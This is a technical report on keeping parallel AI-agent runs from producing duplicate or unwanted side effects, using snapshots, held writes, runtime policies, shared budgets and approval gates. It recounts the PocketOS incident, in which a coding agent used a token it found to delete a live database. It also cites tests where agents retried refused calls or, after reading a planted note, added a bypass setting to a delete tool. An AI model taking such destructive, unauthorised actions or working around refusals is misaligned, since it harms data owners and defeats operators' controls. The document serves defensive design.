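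Git can separate attempts at changing code, but it restores only the files it tracks. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by undoing five scripted agent failures, three times each. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the task could not continue in any of the 15 trials. Deleting untracked files as well reduced the median to zero and allowed the task to continue in 12 trials. In the other three, the agent had changed file permissions, which Git doesn't fully restore.

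### Copies of whole machines

A run can also leave programs active, and a branch of the files doesn't include those. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, copies both the files and the active programs. It waits until no tool call is in progress, freezes the sandbox, saves the memory that has changed since the last snapshot and records the current version of the files. A fork starts a second sandbox from that snapshot, and later changes in either sandbox don't affect the other.

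Most of this work can happen while the model is computing its next step. In replays of recorded runs, a snapshot after every tool call added about 1% to the time for system-administration tasks and less than 3% for software-build tasks. Saving the full state each time added 20% and 59%, respectively.

Planarian can also return a sandbox to an earlier snapshot and then give the agent a summary of what earlier attempts did. This helps an agent looking for one good solution, but it doesn't suit voting, because a run given that summary is no longer independent of the earlier ones. For voting, each fork should start with the conversation as it stood before any attempt.

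Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, used copies of a machine to try out single actions. Their agent operates a desktop computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program. At each step it proposes three actions. The software copies the main machine's disk and memory to three other machines and carries out one proposal on each. Each copy can continue for up to three actions. A judge model compares the screenshots, and the main machine carries out only the first action from the best copy. This is a form of action voting in which the judge compares the results of the candidate actions.

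In one task, the agent had to travel to Neptune in the astronomy program Celestia, and a tutorial suggested three ways to do it. On the copies, pressing a key and double-clicking both left the view on Earth, while right-clicking opened a menu with the needed command. The agent finished in four of the five steps allowed. An agent without copies pressed the key on the main machine and ran out of steps.

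The overall gains were small. With a 32-billion-parameter model, looking two actions ahead raised success on desktop tasks from 43.8% to 48.0% within 15 steps, and from 47.4% to 50.6% within 50. When the agent also had a tutorial for each task, the copies did not significantly improve success. The judge often marked unfinished tasks as finished, even when it had real screenshots of what would happen next.

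Keeping runs apart takes a lot of hardware. Each copy needs its own full disk and memory image because the restore procedure doesn't work with disks that share data. An operator who runs ten tasks at once with three candidates each needs 40 machines. Nguyen and colleagues kept the machines running between steps to save startup time, but every copy still had to load a complete new state each time.

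The copies predicted the main machine's state well. Of the 237,709 states that the software compared, 0.97% differed. In a sample of about 40 mismatches, roughly 70% came from changes to web pages, such as different advertisements. The rest came from differences in how programs ran, such as an installation taking slightly longer on one machine.

### Undoing the losing runs afterwards

Some services offer no branches and can't run inside a copy. The operator can let the runs write to these services and then undo the effects of the runs that aren't chosen, which is called compensation. Planarian does this for databases through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. The proxy saves the rows that a change will affect, passes the change on, and records which rows it added or altered. These steps happen in one database transaction, so a crash can't leave only some of them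 done. To undo the change, the proxy restores the saved rows and deletes the new ones. It rejects any request that it can't reverse.

In a test on 50 database tasks, this and the snapshots together added 3% to the total time. The prototype handles only database commands, and it assumes nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague edited a customer's record after the agent did, restoring the old row would erase the colleague's edit.

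Parallel runs break that assumption. Suppose the account holds $100 and five runs each add $40, one after another, bringing it to $300. The vote picks the third run. Planarian undoes changes in reverse order by restoring saved values. If a harness did this for the four losing runs, it would restore $260, $220, $140 and then $100, erasing the winner's credit. Subtracting $40 four times would leave the correct $140. Restoring saved values therefore works for going back to an earlier point, but it can't remove some runs and keep another that came between them. Planarian avoids the problem by cutting a forked sandbox off from any service whose changes Planarian can only compensate for. Five forks of the support agent could work on their own files, but none could add the credit.

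Compensation also leaves the losing runs' effects visible until it reverses them. It can't recall a sent email, so the harness has to hold emails back until one run is chosen.

### How Atomix holds and releases writes

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with held writes. It groups an agent's reads and writes into a transaction, a set of operations that should take effect together or not at all. For a short task like the support agent's, each run can be one transaction. A small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, lists the resources the tool touches, such as a customer's account. It also supplies an idempotency key and labels the type of effect.

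1. **Execute or hold.** If a write is reversible, such as a refundable booking, Atomix carries it out at once and the agent gets the real reply. If it is bufferable, such as a change to a local file, Atomix defers it and tells the agent that it is staged. If it is irreversible, such as an email, Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that it is queued.
2. **Seal.** When every call in the run has finished, the harness seals the transaction, which closes its list of reads and writes. Without this step, a run could pass the final check and then add another email. If a sealed run tries to add anything, Atomix aborts it.
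3. **Check.** Atomix confirms that earlier work on the same resources has finished and that the run didn't rely on outdated information. The operator can add further checks here.
4. **Commit.** For the chosen run, Atomix carries out the deferred writes, releases the held ones and accepts the reversible ones as final.
5. **Abort.** For each losing run, Atomix goes through the effects in reverse order. It drops the deferred and held writes, which never happened, and compensates the reversible ones.

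The third step uses a precise rule. Atomix gives each call a number that rises over time. Let e(T) be the highest number among the reads and writes of transaction T. Each resource r has a marker called its frontier. The harness may raise the frontier to a number e only when every transaction that touched r and has a number below e has committed or aborted. Transaction T may commit only if:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or changed

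Suppose the five runs end with the numbers 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, all touch the same account, and the vote picks the third. The harness aborts the other four, raises the account's frontier to 30 and lets the third run commit. The rule depends on the harness doing this in the right order. Mohammadi and colleagues found that transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials when they deliberately raised the frontier too early, and waited indefinitely in all 200 when they never raised it.

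To detect stale reads, Atomix keeps a version number for each resource and increments it with every committed write. If the number has changed since a run first read the resource, Atomix aborts the run and retries it from the new state. Atomix misses changes that bypass its adapters, such as a colleague's edit to the account directly in the billing system, because they don't change the version number.

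Atomix doesn't check whether a write is correct. In a test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions. Mohammadi and colleagues then added their own check, which stopped all 22. For the support agent, such a check could compare the customer number and amount with the values that most of the runs produced.

If the operator labels the credit reversible, all five runs add it immediately, and the billing system shows $200 of new credit until Atomix removes four of the five credits. The customer could spend the $200 in the meantime. Labeling the credit irreversible would keep it off the account until the vote, but the agent would then get a placeholder instead of the billing system's real reply.

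### How well Atomix stopped unwanted emails

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails went out from transactions that should have been aborted. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for aborting: a failed tool, a losing run, outdated information, a veto at the final check and a timeout. They wrote simplified versions of the competing methods for the comparison.

| Method | Unwanted emails in 500 trials | In the 100 trials with a losing run |
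|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 |
| Try-Confirm-Cancel | 0 | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 | 0 |
| Atomix with the email mislabeled | 300 | 100 |
| Compensation alone | 400 | 100 |
| No protection | 500 | 100 |

Atomix sent no unwanted emails because, by design, it never contacts the email service for an aborted run. In a matching set of 500 valid transactions, every method sent every email, so Atomix wasn't just blocking all emails. Checkpoint and replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats its calls, sent unwanted emails after tool failures and timeouts. Compensation failed for every abort reason except the veto.

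Try-Confirm-Cancel, in which each tool makes a provisional change that the harness later confirms or cancels, did equally well. It needed about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with about 17 for Atomix's adapters. Another experiment shows that this extra work makes it easier to leave a tool unprotected.

In that experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues ran 200 trials each with 2, 4, 8 and 16 parallel branches, and only one branch won each trial. Three of the methods, including compensation and Try-Confirm-Cancel, protected the database but not the mailbox. Each sent one email for every losing branch, for totals of 200, 600, 1,400 and 3,000. Atomix sent none, and no method left changes from losing branches in the files or the database. If an operator protects only the database, it can therefore be correct after a vote even though customers have received an email from every losing run.

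Atomix had less of an advantage in recovering from errors. On customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted effects, checkpoint and replay completed 16, and none of the other methods completed more than two. Atomix adds about eight microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time the tools take to run. The prototype runs in a single process, so running it across several servers would require further work.

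### Agents that change the same record

Isolation also has to handle agents doing different tasks on the same record. In another test, some agents had to cancel an order while others had to change its delivery address. Each agent read the order, paused to plan and then wrote its change. With four agents and no protection, about five conflicting changes per run went through.

Locking the order during each call barely helped, because agents released the lock while planning. Locking it for the whole task prevented every conflict but made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average, even though the planning pause was artificial and short. Atomix had no conflicts and no measurable waiting.

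The result was similar when GPT-4o-mini did the planning. Without protection, there were three conflicts per run with four agents and seven with eight, while Atomix again had none. Both of its checks on reads were necessary. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed either the record of what an agent had read or the test for outdated information, conflicts returned to nearly five per run.

Replacing the separate frontiers with one lock for everything kept the system safe but made it slow. With 64 agents working on unrelated orders, each task waited an average of 2.4 seconds. Operators who run many tasks at once therefore benefit from listing resources precisely, but a list that is too narrow is dangerous.

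### When the labels are wrong

Atomix relies on the adapters and can't detect when one is wrong. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced four kinds of mistake and ran 200 trials of each.

| Mistake in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists too many resources | No harm, but more waiting |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicts |
| Gives the wrong type of effect | 17 irreversible actions that should not have happened |
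| Has no way to undo a reversible effect | 35 effects left behind, with an alert |

The wrong label did more damage in the email test, where it let through 300 of 500 unwanted emails. The rate depends on how often a run aborts after the mislabeled call, so operators can't use either figure to predict their own rate. If an operator isn't sure whether a service can reverse a write, treating it as irreversible is safer, though somewhat less convenient, because a losing run's write can become permanent if it is wrongly treated as reversible.

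Compensation can also fail when the label is right, for example because the service is down. Atomix marks such effects as unresolved so the operator can handle them. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of compensations fail, Atomix's reports were correct in all 600 trials. With this marking turned off, Atomix reported 36 transactions as clean when they had left effects behind.

### One check before everything goes out

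Cordon, a system built by Chen, Dong and colleagues, holds writes to catch problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent investigating an outage might read logs that contain a password, summarize them and prepare a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the summary may carry the password into the message.

Cordon makes file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent can read back as if they were real. It puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones, so it can trace a message back to the logs the agent used to write it. At the end, it checks all of this together and either commits or discards it.

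Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a harmful action, and it stopped all 45 actions before they took effect. Methods modeled on existing defenses, such as rules for single tools, stopped 14. In one case, a cleanup command would have deleted many files inside a folder where the agent had permission to work. A rule about the folder would have allowed this, but Cordon counted the pending deletions and blocked them. The workflows cover five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result is little evidence of how well it would stop other kinds.

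The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with Cordon and a reviewer who approved every risky action, an increase of 23%. Waiting for approval accounted for all of the increase. Without it, Cordon's runs were about a quarter faster than ordinary ones, partly because blocked runs ended early. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it. Cordon copies the working folder for each command, so large projects start more slowly.

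Cordon handles one run at a time and can't fork a run. An operator could probably make each of five runs a separate Cordon transaction and commit only one, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The table compares the four systems.

| System | What each run or candidate can change privately | What happens with outside services | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarian | Files and running programs | A fork can use a service only if the service has branches | 1–3% more time |
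| One virtual machine per action | A complete desktop computer | Every copy can change them | One full extra machine per candidate |
| Atomix | Deferred writes | Reversible writes happen at once, irreversible ones wait | About 17 lines of code per tool |
| Cordon | A shadow copy of files | Actions wait in an outbox | 23% more time with approvals |

### Isolation in current agent software

Widely used agent software mostly isolates local state. Guo and colleagues compared several products. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, saves the conversation and workflow progress but not the files or programs the agent has changed. OpenClaw, a personal assistant, can restore part of the local state. Podman and E2B, which provide sandboxes, can save, restore and branch both files and running programs. None of the four covers changes in outside services. Running five attempts in five E2B sandboxes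 keeps their files apart, but each attempt can still send an email if it has access to the mail account.

Workflow software such as Temporal helps with a different part of the problem by keeping long processes going after a crash and retrying failed steps. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, developers can write their own rule in Temporal for holding back an outside action, but Temporal has no general rule for existing tools. The closest common practice they identify is the transactional outbox. An application saves a message in its database together with the change that the message announces, and a separate program sends the message after the database commits both. Operators who already have an outbox could extend it to hold the emails of competing runs.

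### A copied machine still reaches the real world

A snapshot of a computer includes its logins. If the support agent's machine is signed in to the company's mailbox, so is every copy, and an email sent from a copy reaches the customer. The method that Nguyen and colleagues used would make this worse for an agent with write access. It tries each candidate action in a separate copy and then repeats the winner on the main machine, so even the winning action takes effect twice. If all three candidates are clicks on "Send", the customer receives four emails.

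This mattered little in their tests, which were desktop tasks such as editing documents. They also left out nine tasks because of Google Drive logins or websites that blocked automated visitors. On a real desktop, the operator would have to cut the copies off from any services they could change. Cordon's sandbox similarly blocks commands from reaching any network address that the tool's settings don't allow. But the copies can then no longer show what a website would do, which was the reason for making them.

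### Later steps may need a real reply

Holding a write avoids this problem but leaves the agent without a result. Suppose the support agent has to open a ticket, comment on it and email its number to the customer. The ticketing system assigns the number when it creates the ticket, so if the harness holds that write, the agent has only a placeholder to use in the next two steps. If later steps only copy the placeholder, the harness can replace it with the real number at the commit. This doesn't work if the agent has to make a decision based on the reply, such as whether to choose another flight because the first one is full.

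Atomix therefore carries out reversible writes immediately, so the agent can work with real replies. In its main example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and gets real confirmations, while only the final email waits. With five runs, five sets of reservations exist until the vote. A run that later loses the vote may take the last seat on a flight, and the other runs then find the flight full. Cancelling the four losing sets may also cost money.

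A held write can also fail after the run has ended. The mail service may reject an address that the agent could have corrected if it had received the error during the run. The harness then has to start the agent again or ask a person.

### Two irreversible actions can't be all-or-nothing

Some commits release more than one irreversible action, such as a bank transfer and an email that announces it. The harness has to carry out one first. If the transfer goes through and the mail service then rejects the email, the harness can neither finish the job nor reverse the transfer.

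Databases solve this with two-phase commit. Each database first guarantees that it can complete its part, and the coordinator orders the commit only when it has every guarantee. Ordinary banks, mail servers and websites don't offer such guarantees to one another's customers. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software placed in front of the services can supply them. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which actions went out and which failed.

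The order of the writes can limit the damage. If only one action in the task is irreversible, the harness can make the reversible changes first and do that action last. For the support agent, this means adding the credit and then sending the email. If the mail service refuses the message, the harness can still remove the credit. If the email went first and the credit then failed, the customer would have a promise of $40 that the company hadn't paid. When a task has two irreversible actions, the operator should start with the one that is acceptable on its own. For example, a transfer should come before the email about it, because a customer who receives only the transfer still has their money.

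## Runtime policies that count across runs

Holding a write back delays it without checking whether it should take effect. Atomix, for example, still commits an invalid write unless the operator adds a check. One such check is a runtime policy, a rule that software outside the model applies to each tool call before the call runs.

When the support agent asks to add a credit, the harness passes the request to the policy software, including the customer number and the amount. The software checks the request against its rules, then allows the call, blocks it and returns an error, changes it (by removing an attachment, for example), or holds it until a person decides. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lists several kinds of call that such software should reject: those that are malformed (such as a credit with no amount), don't fit the current state of the records, skip a required earlier step, or would do something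 the company never permits.

If a limit exists only as an instruction in the prompt, such as "never credit more than $50", the model usually complies, but nothing stops the call if it requests $400 anyway. Each extra run is another chance for the model to ignore the instruction, whereas software that compares the requested amount with the limit gives the same result in every run.

### The PocketOS deletion

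PocketOS sells booking software to car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains, but that also worked for every other operation at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent sent one request to delete the volume, which held the live database and its backups, and Railway's software deleted it without asking for confirmation.

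The agent had written instructions against destructive commands. The one it quoted in its later explanation forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover a request to a hosting provider, so the model had to infer that the same caution applied. A simple runtime policy might have failed too. The agent sent its request from a general command line, so a rule that blocked a tool named "delete_database" would not have caught it. A token with narrower permissions, or a check in Railway's own service, would have worked whichever tool the agent used.

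Accounts differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Crane wrote in his first post that the newest usable backup was three months old, and Techzine likewise reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both later said Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Techzine's version matches the situation before the recovery, so the loss was probably temporary, though PocketOS's customers spent more than a day without recent bookings.

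In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab adds that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before making a deletion final, but the older interface that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay there, so the same mistake can be undone for two days. Abdelwahab also writes that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace or project, but the setup steps didn't make the choice obvious. Crane had written that no such restriction existed.

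### Rules in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small language for runtime rules. Each rule has a trigger, one or more checks and an enforcement. In this language, a $50 limit on credits could look like this:

```
rule @limit_credit
trigger add_credit
check credit_over_50
enforce stop
end
```

The software evaluates the rule whenever the agent asks for `add_credit`. The check, `credit_over_50`, stands for a short Python function that examines the request and returns true or false. If every check in a rule returns true, the software applies the enforcement, which here ends the run. It could instead ask the user, make the model reconsider, or carry out a different action. AgentSpec was built on LangChain and can step in before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

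In the main test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, such as posting private files online. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report over 90%, which matches these counts only if you exclude two categories where the agent's programs did not contain the intended flaw. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Since every instruction was risky, the test doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

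A second test used an agent that controlled a robot. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, but it also completed slightly fewer safe tasks (54.3% instead of 58.6%). The rules added only milliseconds of delay.

These results are close to the best case, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky programs and 71% of the robot hazards.

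An AgentSpec check receives the user's request and the steps of the current run, so it can count the credits within that run. It misses credits from the other four runs unless the operator connects it to a record that all the runs share.

### Policies written for each task

Fixed rules suit an agent with one job, but a general assistant needs different rules for different tasks. It should be allowed to send money when the user asks for a refund, for example, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. This model normally receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so a hostile email that the agent reads later can't influence the policy. The exception is when the user tells the agent to follow instructions from an outside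 source, such as a to-do list on a web page.

A Sapien policy describes the permitted order of calls. For the support agent, it might be:

```
find_customer@c . add_credit(customer=PREDICATE(is_c), amount=40) . send_email
```

Each dot means "then". `@c` saves the result of the customer search, and the function `is_c` compares the credit's customer number with that result. The software converts the policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them, and tracks the agent's progress through it. It blocks a credit before the search, or a second credit, because the automaton's current state permits no credit.

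Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then looking for any series of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simpler policy that lists the permitted tools for each task but doesn't limit their use. The figures for long tasks come from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | Short tasks (AgentDojo) | Long tasks (Toolathlon) |
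|---|---|---|
| Attacks that a tool list rules out | 83–87% | 32% |
| Attacks that Sapien rules out | 93–95% | 65% |
| Tasks lost compared with no policy | 1–5 of 97 | up to 4% |
| Time to write the policy | 43–100 seconds | 148 seconds |
| Average time per task without Sapien | 12–62 seconds | 548 seconds |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 seconds | 679 seconds |

Checking a call takes less than a millisecond unless the policy uses a language model to judge text. More than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as a false statement in a file the agent had permission to write.

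Blocking calls can raise task success instead of lowering it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a benchmark where this happened because the blocked writes would have damaged the records in ways the agent couldn't repair.

Sapien wouldn't reliably catch the support agent's worst mistake. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to reply to Bob when the inbox contains two Bobs. The policy permits a reply to either, and it would likewise permit an action on either of two customers with the same name. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns a written policy into checks on tool calls, has a related gap. In a banking test with two models, the benchmark counted 46.5% and 44.1% of attacks as successful without the checks and none with them. However, some payments planted by the attacker still went through to payees the account holder already knew.

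A Sapien policy also tracks only one agent's progress. If the harness starts five runs, each with its own copy of the policy, every copy permits one credit.

### Why a limit on each call fails

Suppose the company sets a limit of $50 per credit:

```
before add_credit(ticket, customer, amount):
    if amount > 50: block
    otherwise: allow
```

Five runs each ask for $40, so all five calls pass and the customer receives $200. A lower limit doesn't help, because any limit that lets the correct credit through once lets it through five times. The operator needs a limit on the total for the ticket, whichever run makes the request:

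```
before add_credit(ticket, customer, amount):
    in one atomic step:
        if total[ticket] + amount > 40: block
        otherwise: add amount to total[ticket] and allow
```

The first credit brings the total to $40. The software blocks a second credit because it would bring the total to $80. The five runs have to share one stored total, since separate counters would each start at zero.

For the shared rule to work, the harness should supply the ticket number, because a model could start a new total by entering a different one. The limit should apply to each ticket, not each customer. Otherwise, a run that picks the wrong customer would still have that customer's full $40 available. If the connection drops and the harness resends a credit with its original idempotency key, the software should recognize the key and count the credit only once.

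The shared limit caps the damage but doesn't choose the right run. If the runs write directly, the money still goes to whichever customer's request arrives first, as it does with a task-wide idempotency key. An operator who wants the vote to decide still has to hold the writes until the vote is complete, with the limit as a backstop in case the hold fails.

### Checking and recording in one step

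If the software checks the total and records the new credit in two separate steps, simultaneous runs can exceed the limit. All five could read a total of $0 and find that $40 fits within the limit before any of them records its credit. The customer again receives $200, although every check was correct when it ran. Checking the total and recording the credit in one atomic step, as with an idempotency key, prevents this.

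Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, tested 256 simultaneous transfers against a shared budget with room for 50. When the check and the transfer were separate steps, about 80 transfers went through on average. This happened even with Cedar, an established policy engine, because other transfers changed the total after Cedar had approved a request. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, locks the relevant budget from the check until the transfer is complete, and it let exactly 50 through in every trial.

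One lock for the whole company would also be safe, but it would make unrelated work wait. With 10 milliseconds of work per transfer, MasuGate handled about 86 transfers a second across 16 separate budgets, compared with 53 for a single lock. A lock on each ticket is enough for the support agent.

Every shared total needs to be checked and updated in one step. Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing process with 256 scripted orders, each subject to a daily spending limit, a team budget and the stock available. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72 orders, but only 59 were valid. The toolkit's built-in spending counter checks and charges in one step, and no agent exceeded its daily limit. But the rules for team budgets and stock relied on totals that other orders could change before the purchase took effect. MasuGate completed about 71 orders, all of them valid.

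The policy software and the billing system usually have separate databases, so one transaction can't cover both. The software can instead reserve the $40, send the request, and mark the reservation as spent or release it. After a timeout, it should keep the reservation until it knows the outcome, because releasing it early would let another run add a second credit while the first is still pending. Peng and Wu recommend a similar procedure for outside services but haven't built it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, counts outstanding reservations against daily, weekly and monthly budgets, and it checks those budgets and makes each new reservation in a single step.

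These guarantees cover only the writes that go through the policy software. If a colleague adds a credit directly in the billing system, the policy software's total is wrong until the credit is recorded there too.

### Credentials, budgets and a shared stop

The most dependable control is to give most runs no write access to the billing system. Each run gets a read-only credential for that system and puts its proposed credit on the pending list. Only the component that commits the chosen run's writes has a credential that can add credits. If another run ignores its instructions and bypasses the policy software, the billing system still rejects the write.

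PocketOS shows that a read-only credential does little good if the agent can open a file that contains a stronger one, so the operator has to keep other tokens out of the runs' sandboxes. Short-lived tokens also reduce the risk. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's current connection for agents issues them after the user signs in through a browser and stores none on disk. If a task needs a real reply in the middle of a run, such as a new ticket's number, the operator can grant write access to that one operation and keep the rest read-only.

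Rate limits slow damage, giving people time to notice it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) limits the number of tool calls and blocked every repeated-call attack in its tests. But a limit of one credit a minute would still let all five credits through within five minutes, and no rate limit would have stopped PocketOS's single delete request. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that applies both per-minute limits and a per-workflow budget, and blocks requests once either is used up.

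Some systems divide a budget among agents instead of sharing one total. In *Concordat* (2026), an agent that delegates work also transfers part of its budget, and the software subtracts that part from the agent's own budget so that it can't be spent twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating. Dividing a budget works for computing costs, which come in small amounts, but not for the $40 credit, because giving each of five runs $8 would block all of them, including the correct one.

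The operator also needs a way to stop all the runs together. If one run tries to delete a customer's account, the others may be about to do the same, since they started from the same instruction and may have read the same hostile email. The operator can keep a stop flag next to the shared totals and have the policy software check the flag and the limit in one atomic step. Once anyone sets the flag, the software blocks every further write from the group. It should also revoke the runs' credentials, because the flag can't stop a run that bypasses the software. Requests already on their way can still take effect, so the operator has to check for late writes.

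### Repeated attempts against one rule

Every set of rules misses some harmful requests, so the chance that one gets through grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a mistake grows with the number of runs. If a rule misses 2% of bad variants and the agent may try 50 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, even though the rule's miss rate hasn't changed. Repeated attempts can expose gaps in the rule much as best-of-N selection can find a good answer.

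In Sapien's tests, agents under the simpler tool list sometimes requested a tool that the list left out, and kept asking until they reached the test's limit of 200 retries. An agent can also learn from a refusal what to change. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, tested a delete tool that refused any request without the setting "confirm=true" and named the setting in its refusal message. When a planted note told agents to delete a tax record but didn't mention the setting, the models added it themselves, and 127 of 169 attempted deletions succeeded.

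Refusals should therefore count against the whole task. The table's figures hold if a rule misses 2% of bad variants and the attempts are independent.

| Limit on refusals | Bad attempts possible | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three for the whole task | 3 | 5.9% |
| Three for each of five runs | 15 | 26% |
| None, with 50 attempts | 50 | 64% |

Starting a new run must not reset the count, or the agent gets three more attempts each time.

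Real attempts aren't fully independent. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same request, so exact repeats add nothing, and many variants fail for the same reason. That lowers the chance below 64%. But a gap that lets one run through will probably let others through. For example, if a rule limits credits but not refunds, every run that tries a refund gets through. When a language model does the checking, even an identical request may pass on a later attempt, because the checker's output can vary.

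Most refusals in ordinary work are harmless. On the long tasks, Sapien blocked an average of 2.16 calls per task, and agents found a permitted alternative within one retry for 84% of those calls. Five runs of such a task would produce about 11 refusals, so a strict shared limit of three would stop a lot of good work. The operator can instead count refusals by kind, ignoring malformed requests and skipped steps but counting attempts at prohibited writes. Refusals under the $40 limit also need an exception, because five correct runs that write directly produce four of them by design. When the count reaches its limit, the harness stops the group and passes the task to a person.

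### Why tool labels can't decide

The Model Context Protocol has optional labels that mark a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent. A policy could use these labels to let read-only tools run freely and check the rest, but it would depend on the tool's provider, who writes the labels, because a false label looks the same as a true one. *Class ToolAnnotations*, a page of the protocol's developer documentation, says that software should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

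Many tools have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers from the protocol's official registry. The 195 that responded offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no labels. The programs that connect to these servers also rarely use the labels. Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source programs and toolkits, and in 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing by default.

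Even an accurate label can mislead when runs repeat. Model Context Protocol advises providers to mark additive operations as non-destructive. A provider could therefore label a tool that adds a $40 credit as non-destructive, yet five runs that each add the credit would overpay the customer by $160. The idempotent label covers only repeated calls with the same arguments, so it doesn't apply if the five runs send different notes or choose different customers.

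An operator can safely use an unverified label to add a restriction, but not to remove one. If a server marks a tool as destructive, the policy can apply extra checks, and a false label only causes some delay. If the server marks a tool as read-only, the policy should ignore the label until someone has verified it.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the tool's code instead. Its example is a tool that also sends usage data over the network, although its description mentions only writing a file. The prototype traces every file and network operation the code could perform, and a small sandbox around each operation enforces the limits for that call. In three test scenarios, the prototype allowed all the intended actions and blocked all the unwanted ones. None of the three alternatives did both. The test was tiny, the prototype handles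 only tools written in Rust, and the tool's developer has to add the sandboxes.

For the support agent's few tools, the operator can do a simpler version by hand. They can try each tool on a dummy account, look at what changed, and keep their own list of which tools write and whether a repeat is safe. The policy software then uses that list and blocks any tool that isn't on it. The operator should repeat the test whenever the provider updates a tool, since the update may change what the tool does without changing its name.

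## Human approval before a write

An approval gate holds a write until a person accepts or refuses it. A runtime policy can limit the support agent to one $40 credit per ticket, but it can't identify which of two customers with the same name should get the money, as a person who reads the ticket usually can. Extra runs can weaken the gate because they produce more requests, and people who receive many requests tend to stop reading them.

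### The steps of an approval gate

Suppose the harness has run the support agent five times, counted the votes and chosen one pending list that contains a credit and an email. The gate then works as follows.

1. **Pause.** The harness saves both writes and stops. The agent has no credential that can add a credit, so it can't go ahead without an answer.
2. **Show.** The harness displays the exact amount, the full text of the email and the target of each write. It looks up the target in the billing system instead of copying the agent's description.
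3. **Record.** The harness stores the decision, the reviewer's name, the time and a fingerprint of all the arguments.
4. **Check.** Just before the write, the harness reads the account and the ticket again. If either has changed since the reviewer saw it, the harness asks again.
5. **Execute once.** The harness marks the approval as used and sends the write with the task's idempotency key.

The information on the approval screen determines whether the reviewer can catch a mistake. "Add $40 to customer 7731" looks equally reasonable whether or not 7731 is the right customer. If the screen also shows that customer 7713 opened the ticket, the reviewer can easily see the mismatch. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

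According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt is a raw command on a single line. User review contributed to 105 of 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

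The harness also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent requires user input for purchases but can sometimes continue without feedback it has asked for. The harness should treat silence as a refusal when the request is for a payment.

### Why an approval should cover only one write

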